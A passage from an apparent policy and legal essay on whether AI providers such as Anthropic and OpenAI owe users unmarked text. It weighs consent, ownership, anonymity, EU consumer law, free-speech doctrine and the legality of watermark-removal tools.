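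**Ownership.** Under OpenAI's terms, the user owns the output, as between the user and the company. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company assigns its rights in the output, "if any", to users who comply with the terms. A user might reasonably argue that a company has not fully handed over the text if it alone holds the key to a watermark in it.

But these clauses transfer the text the software produced, including the watermark's pattern. The words "if any" also matter, because text written entirely by a model may have no copyright to transfer. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. Ownership is a good argument for letting users change the words afterwards, but a much weaker one for requiring providers to generate different words.

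People can't protect themselves against a change they can't see. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that Claude's answers carry no visible label, so someone who never reads help pages has barely consented to the watermark and may already have submitted watermarked work.

The argument from consent is strongest outside the EU. Within the EU, a provider can answer that the law requires the mark whether or not the user agrees. It can't say this to a Canadian using Claude to write to another Canadian, because marking that text is the company's own choice, even though EU law led to the marking.

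**Anonymity.** *On AI Text Watermarking* (Erz, 2026) mentions a 1963 study that used word statistics to identify who wrote the *Federalist Papers*, essays in favour of the US Constitution published under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788. Someone with similar reasons to hide today could have an assistant rewrite an essay to disguise their style, but a watermark makes that a little less safe. Police can apply for Anthropic's detector, and a positive result would show them which company's records to request.

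A mark that uses the same key for everybody doesn't distinguish the writer from millions of other users. A promise never to put an identity in the mark therefore meets most of this concern, but it doesn't help if people start to treat marked text as suspect. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards raises this worry in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), asking whether automated moderation will come to treat a mark, or even a missing one, as a sign that content is deceptive or unlawful. An anonymous writer could then lose readers without ever being identified. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier this year which found that no major platform was filtering by watermark yet.

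### Arguments against

Siegler, who strongly objects to Claude's mark, concedes that many people want to know whether AI wrote what they are reading, and that in legal proceedings they may need to. Readers of a product review assume that somebody used the product, and if nobody did, good prose doesn't make up for that.

For now the mark serves readers only indirectly, because ordinary readers can't test for it. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, text detection must open to non-experts once more reliable methods are established. That would make the argument from readers' interests much stronger. Until then, the argument depends on journalists, researchers and other approved bodies checking texts for the public.

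If only one company watermarks its text, the watermark does little to help readers judge whether an unflagged text is machine-written. Suppose three companies each produce a third of the machine-written text in circulation, and half of all texts are machine-written. A shared detector finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. If one company marks its text, an unflagged text still has a 42% chance of being machine-written. The chance falls to 32% if two companies do so and 17% if all three do.

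Each company that joins in watermarking improves the result by more than the one before. But the last company also has the most to gain from staying out, since it can attract every customer who dislikes the mark. OpenAI's 2023 survey suggests that quite a few do. Users face the same problem, because each benefits when other people's text is marked but might still prefer their own unmarked. Economists call this a public-good problem, and the usual remedy is a rule that applies to everyone.

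This is the best argument against a general right to unmarked text, though it would be stronger if people couldn't run open models without a watermark.

**The provider is asking users to give up very little** if watermarking leaves average quality unchanged, as the mathematics and the tests described earlier suggest. The main exception is work that repeats the same request, where a fixed key makes the answers more alike.

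Erz uses language models in his own research and says nobody knows how watermarks affect such uses. The published method could bias results when a model classifies text. Suppose a researcher has a model sort 10,000 reviews, and every answer begins "This review is mostly", followed by "positive" or "negative". If the watermark uses only those four words as context, each label's keyed score is the same in every answer. Suppose also that 2,000 of the reviews are so mixed that the model gives each label a probability of one half. Without a watermark, the model would call about 1,000 of these positive, but with a one-layer tournament and a key that favours "positive" in this context, it would call about 1,500 positive.

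Another key might favour "negative" or neither label, so there is no bias on average over keys. But the researcher gets answers marked with only one key and can't see which label it favours. Varying the wording of the answers should spread the effect out. A researcher who doesn't know about the watermark has no reason to do that, so even users who get equally good prose have a practical reason to want to be told.

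**Disclosure may be enough.** Providers don't ask users to approve each round of training, and a product would be unworkable if users could veto every change. On this view, a company that explains its watermark treats users fairly, because they can then leave, rewrite the text or keep using the product.

The argument for disclosure is persuasive if users see the explanation in time and can switch to another provider. A Canadian who dislikes Claude's mark can use ChatGPT, which leaves text unmarked there by default. In France, the large assistants all have to mark their text, so disclosure lets users plan, but they have little choice between providers. Disclosure also doesn't help people who never see it, such as a co-author who is emailed a marked paragraph.

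### Calculators, spellcheckers and printers

James Padolsey suggests that if calculators had left traces in their results, they might have met the same suspicion as AI chat assistants. The comparison appeals to people who see the watermark as a stigma.

A calculator couldn't leave a trace of this kind, because the trace depends on a choice between possible outputs and a sum has only one right answer. A shopkeeper also doesn't care who added up a bill as long as the total is right, while someone reading a condolence letter or a witness statement takes it as evidence of what a person felt or saw. The comparison therefore works well for a user manual, which only has to be correct, but badly for a witness statement.

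Spellcheckers are a closer comparison because they work on language. But a spellchecker mostly offers the one correct form of a word the writer has already chosen. A watermark leaves almost no trace in such a correction, so light spellchecking already works much as Padolsey wants. The comparison fails when the assistant writes the paragraph, because then it also chooses the words. As he says, there is no sharp line between the two cases, but they still differ, and the mark gets gradually stronger as the assistant chooses more of the words.

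Printers are the most uncomfortable comparison for the providers. Many colour laser printers put a faint grid of yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers and found the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Buyers had paid for a device that secretly marked their pages for other people's use, mainly that of investigators looking for counterfeiters, and they couldn't turn the marking off.

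Like the printer dots, a watermark is invisible, applies to innocent documents and helps third parties. But the dots identify one machine and the time of printing, while Anthropic says its mark contains nothing that could be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. The companies also announced their text marks, whereas outsiders had to discover what the dots meant. The dots are milder in one respect, because they don't affect the wording. Anyone with a blue light and the published code can also read them, while users have to trust the provider about what the watermark contains. The printer case is therefore a good argument against secrecy and adding a user number, but a weaker one against a mark that only identifies the provider.

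Edwards offers people who use the results a comparison with car registration. A car's registered keeper may not have been driving at the time of an accident, but it is still legally useful to know who the keeper is, as long as nobody treats the register as proof of who was driving. The comparison fits a text mark well, except that anyone, including the keeper, can read a number plate.

### What do the contracts promise?

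Neither company promises unmarked text in its consumer terms. In its European terms, OpenAI says it doesn't promise to offer its services "in their current form for any particular period of time". It also says that other users may receive similar output, which would make it hard to complain that the mark makes answers more alike. OpenAI does promise at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user. Whether a watermark is such a change depends on the evidence about quality. A user whose clients refuse marked work would have a stronger claim of material harm than one who uses the assistant to plan a holiday.

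Under the terms that took effect in October 2025, Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and may modify the service at any time without notice. It also limits its total liability to $100 or the fees from the previous six months, whichever is higher. The company adds that local law may override some of these limits, which matters in Europe.

Anthropic says the mark doesn't change who owns an output or affect users' rights under its terms. That is probably correct, largely because the terms never gave users a right to a particular kind of text.

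### Does EU consumer law help?

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019) guarantees consumers that a digital service will match its contract, have the qualities they can reasonably expect, and be fit for its usual purposes. The test of fitness takes account of existing EU law. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI text, so an EU consumer could hardly argue that an ordinary chat answer is defective because it carries a mark.

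The Directive also lets a provider change a service during a subscription, beyond what the guarantee requires, if the contract allows the change for a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the provider explains the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the provider must give notice in advance, and the consumer can normally cancel free of charge within 30 days. The right to cancel would mostly help someone who has paid for a year, because they could recover money for the remaining months.

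Complying with a new law looks like a valid reason. A complaint would be stronger if it concerned text that the AI Act exempts, such as a lightly corrected letter, because the law didn't require the company to mark it. But the mark is also faintest in such text, and the harm is hardest to show. Also, the Directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so many of the loudest critics, who write for a living, may not qualify when they use Claude for work.

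EU law on misleading commercial practices may matter more. A company that tells customers its mark does not affect quality must be able to support that claim. If later tests found a loss of quality that matters to buyers, the advertising could be unlawful even though the law required the mark. No court seems to have ruled on a text watermark under either set of rules.

### Is a compulsory mark compelled speech?

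The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what governments can do, so it gives Claude's users no claim against Anthropic. If a chatbot's output is the provider's own speech, the amendment might even protect Anthropic from a US law requiring it to supply unmarked text. Courts haven't settled whose speech the output is, or whether it is speech at all. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that the output was speech.

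The question would become practical if an American state required watermarks in text. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising, provided the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. A state could argue that "a model helped write this" is such information. But most chat answers aren't advertising, and readers learn nothing directly from a pattern they can't see.

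The burden of a hidden watermark would be light compared with that of a visible label, because it doesn't cover anything up. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-made election content, partly because the label it required on parody could have filled the screen. Opponents of watermarks would cite *McIntyre* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. That law made authors give their names, whereas a watermark identifies only a tool. The precedent would be much stronger against a mark that identified the user.

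None of this applies to Article 50(2), which is European law. The closest equivalent is Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information. The EU may restrict that freedom by law if the restriction is proportionate. The restriction seems modest because the mark doesn't require anyone to change what they say, but a court would also have to consider how little the mark does to stop people who set out to deceive.

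### May a user remove the mark?

Edwards explains that the marking duties in Article 50 of the AI Act bind providers, not people who edit text. She was writing about Guillaume Meyer, a developer who released a tool that he says removes Claude's mark. In her view, he has not breached the Act.

The Code doesn't forbid rewriting either. Its final version only requires providers' terms to ban intentionally removing or tampering with "metadata markings", such as the signed record in an image file. ArentFox Schiff and a summary that Gruber quotes both describe a required ban on removing the watermark, from which Gruber draws the absurd conclusion that users may not rephrase an answer. The confusion may come from an earlier draft, which expected providers to discourage people from removing marks in general. The final version does bar signatories from selling or promoting tools made to get round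 the marks.

A provider can still go further in its own terms. Edwards found nothing in Anthropic's consumer terms that directly covers watermark removal, but says that a ban on "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" could cover it. OpenAI's European terms have a similar clause. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, ban removing signs of AI origin only for synthetic voices. That suggests the company didn't set out to ban their removal from text, although the general clause still applies.

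Someone who reworks a paragraph because it reads badly is hardly bypassing a protective measure, but a user who runs a removal tool and changes nothing else is in a weaker position and could in theory lose their account or be sued for breach of contract. Edwards doubts that Anthropic would sue someone like Meyer, because doing so would bring bad publicity.

How people use the text afterwards carries more risk. OpenAI forbids users to present output as human-generated when it wasn't, and Anthropic forbids using its services to deceive anyone. Both rules apply even if the watermark is gone. Edwards also expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat the use of a removal tool as damaging evidence. A student who edits openly and keeps the drafts is therefore safer than one who pastes the essay into a tool that advertises clean text.

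Two other laws come up in this debate. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make or supply tools for hacking. Edwards thinks the law is worth considering, but that watermark removal tools are probably legal, since the offence requires intent and any text editor strips out metadata. US copyright law forbids removing information about a work's author or owner in order to help conceal infringement. A watermark that shows only that Claude was probably involved doesn't appear to be such information.

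### Which duties follow?

A provider can owe its users something without owing them unmarked text.

| Possible duty | Arguments that support it | Present practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users about the mark | Consent, loyalty, ownership | Both companies have published explanations, but Claude's answers carry no label |
| Publish error rates | Readers' interests, protection from false accusations | OpenAI has published some, while Anthropic's public pages give none |
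| Keep users' identities out of the mark | Anonymity, loyalty | Anthropic rules this out for the mark and the key, OpenAI for what its detector reports |
| Supply unmarked text | Loyalty, and consent where no law requires the mark | OpenAI does by default outside the EU, Anthropic doesn't |

The duty to tell users about watermarks has the widest support. Even the argument that disclosure can replace consent assumes that the disclosure reaches users. A help page is a weak way to meet this duty, because the people with the most at stake, such as students about to hand in essays, have no particular reason to look there.

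People who see provenance as a public good need a detector's error rates to judge how reliable its results are, and those who fear an accusation need them to contest one. Rijo could report that OpenAI's mark is often missed after editing because the company published the figures. The Code doesn't guarantee that other providers will do the same. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it lets signatories demonstrate compliance with documented internal tests, which the authorities can review but an accused writer may never see. It does require providers to supply a signed and dated record of a detector's result on request, which would at least prevent arguments about what the detector reported.

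Readers lose nothing from the duty not to identify users, because they can learn that a model was involved without learning who used it. The duty also removes the most troubling part of the comparison with printers.

A duty to supply unmarked text is different because it conflicts with the shared good. Each user who receives unmarked text under it makes the absence of a detected watermark less informative for everyone else. Only the argument from loyalty supports this duty directly, and a loyal provider can still have openly declared duties to other people, such as the one set by EU law. The case for a general duty to supply unmarked text is weak at present, though the balance may change, since OpenAI says that views on the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks are still developing.

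The case against marking is stronger for a private answer to someone outside the EU. No law requires the mark, no reader benefits from it, and the user may never have heard of it. Anthropic says it can't yet limit the mark by region in a durable way. That is a reason for delay, but it becomes less convincing the longer ChatGPT limits its own mark by region.
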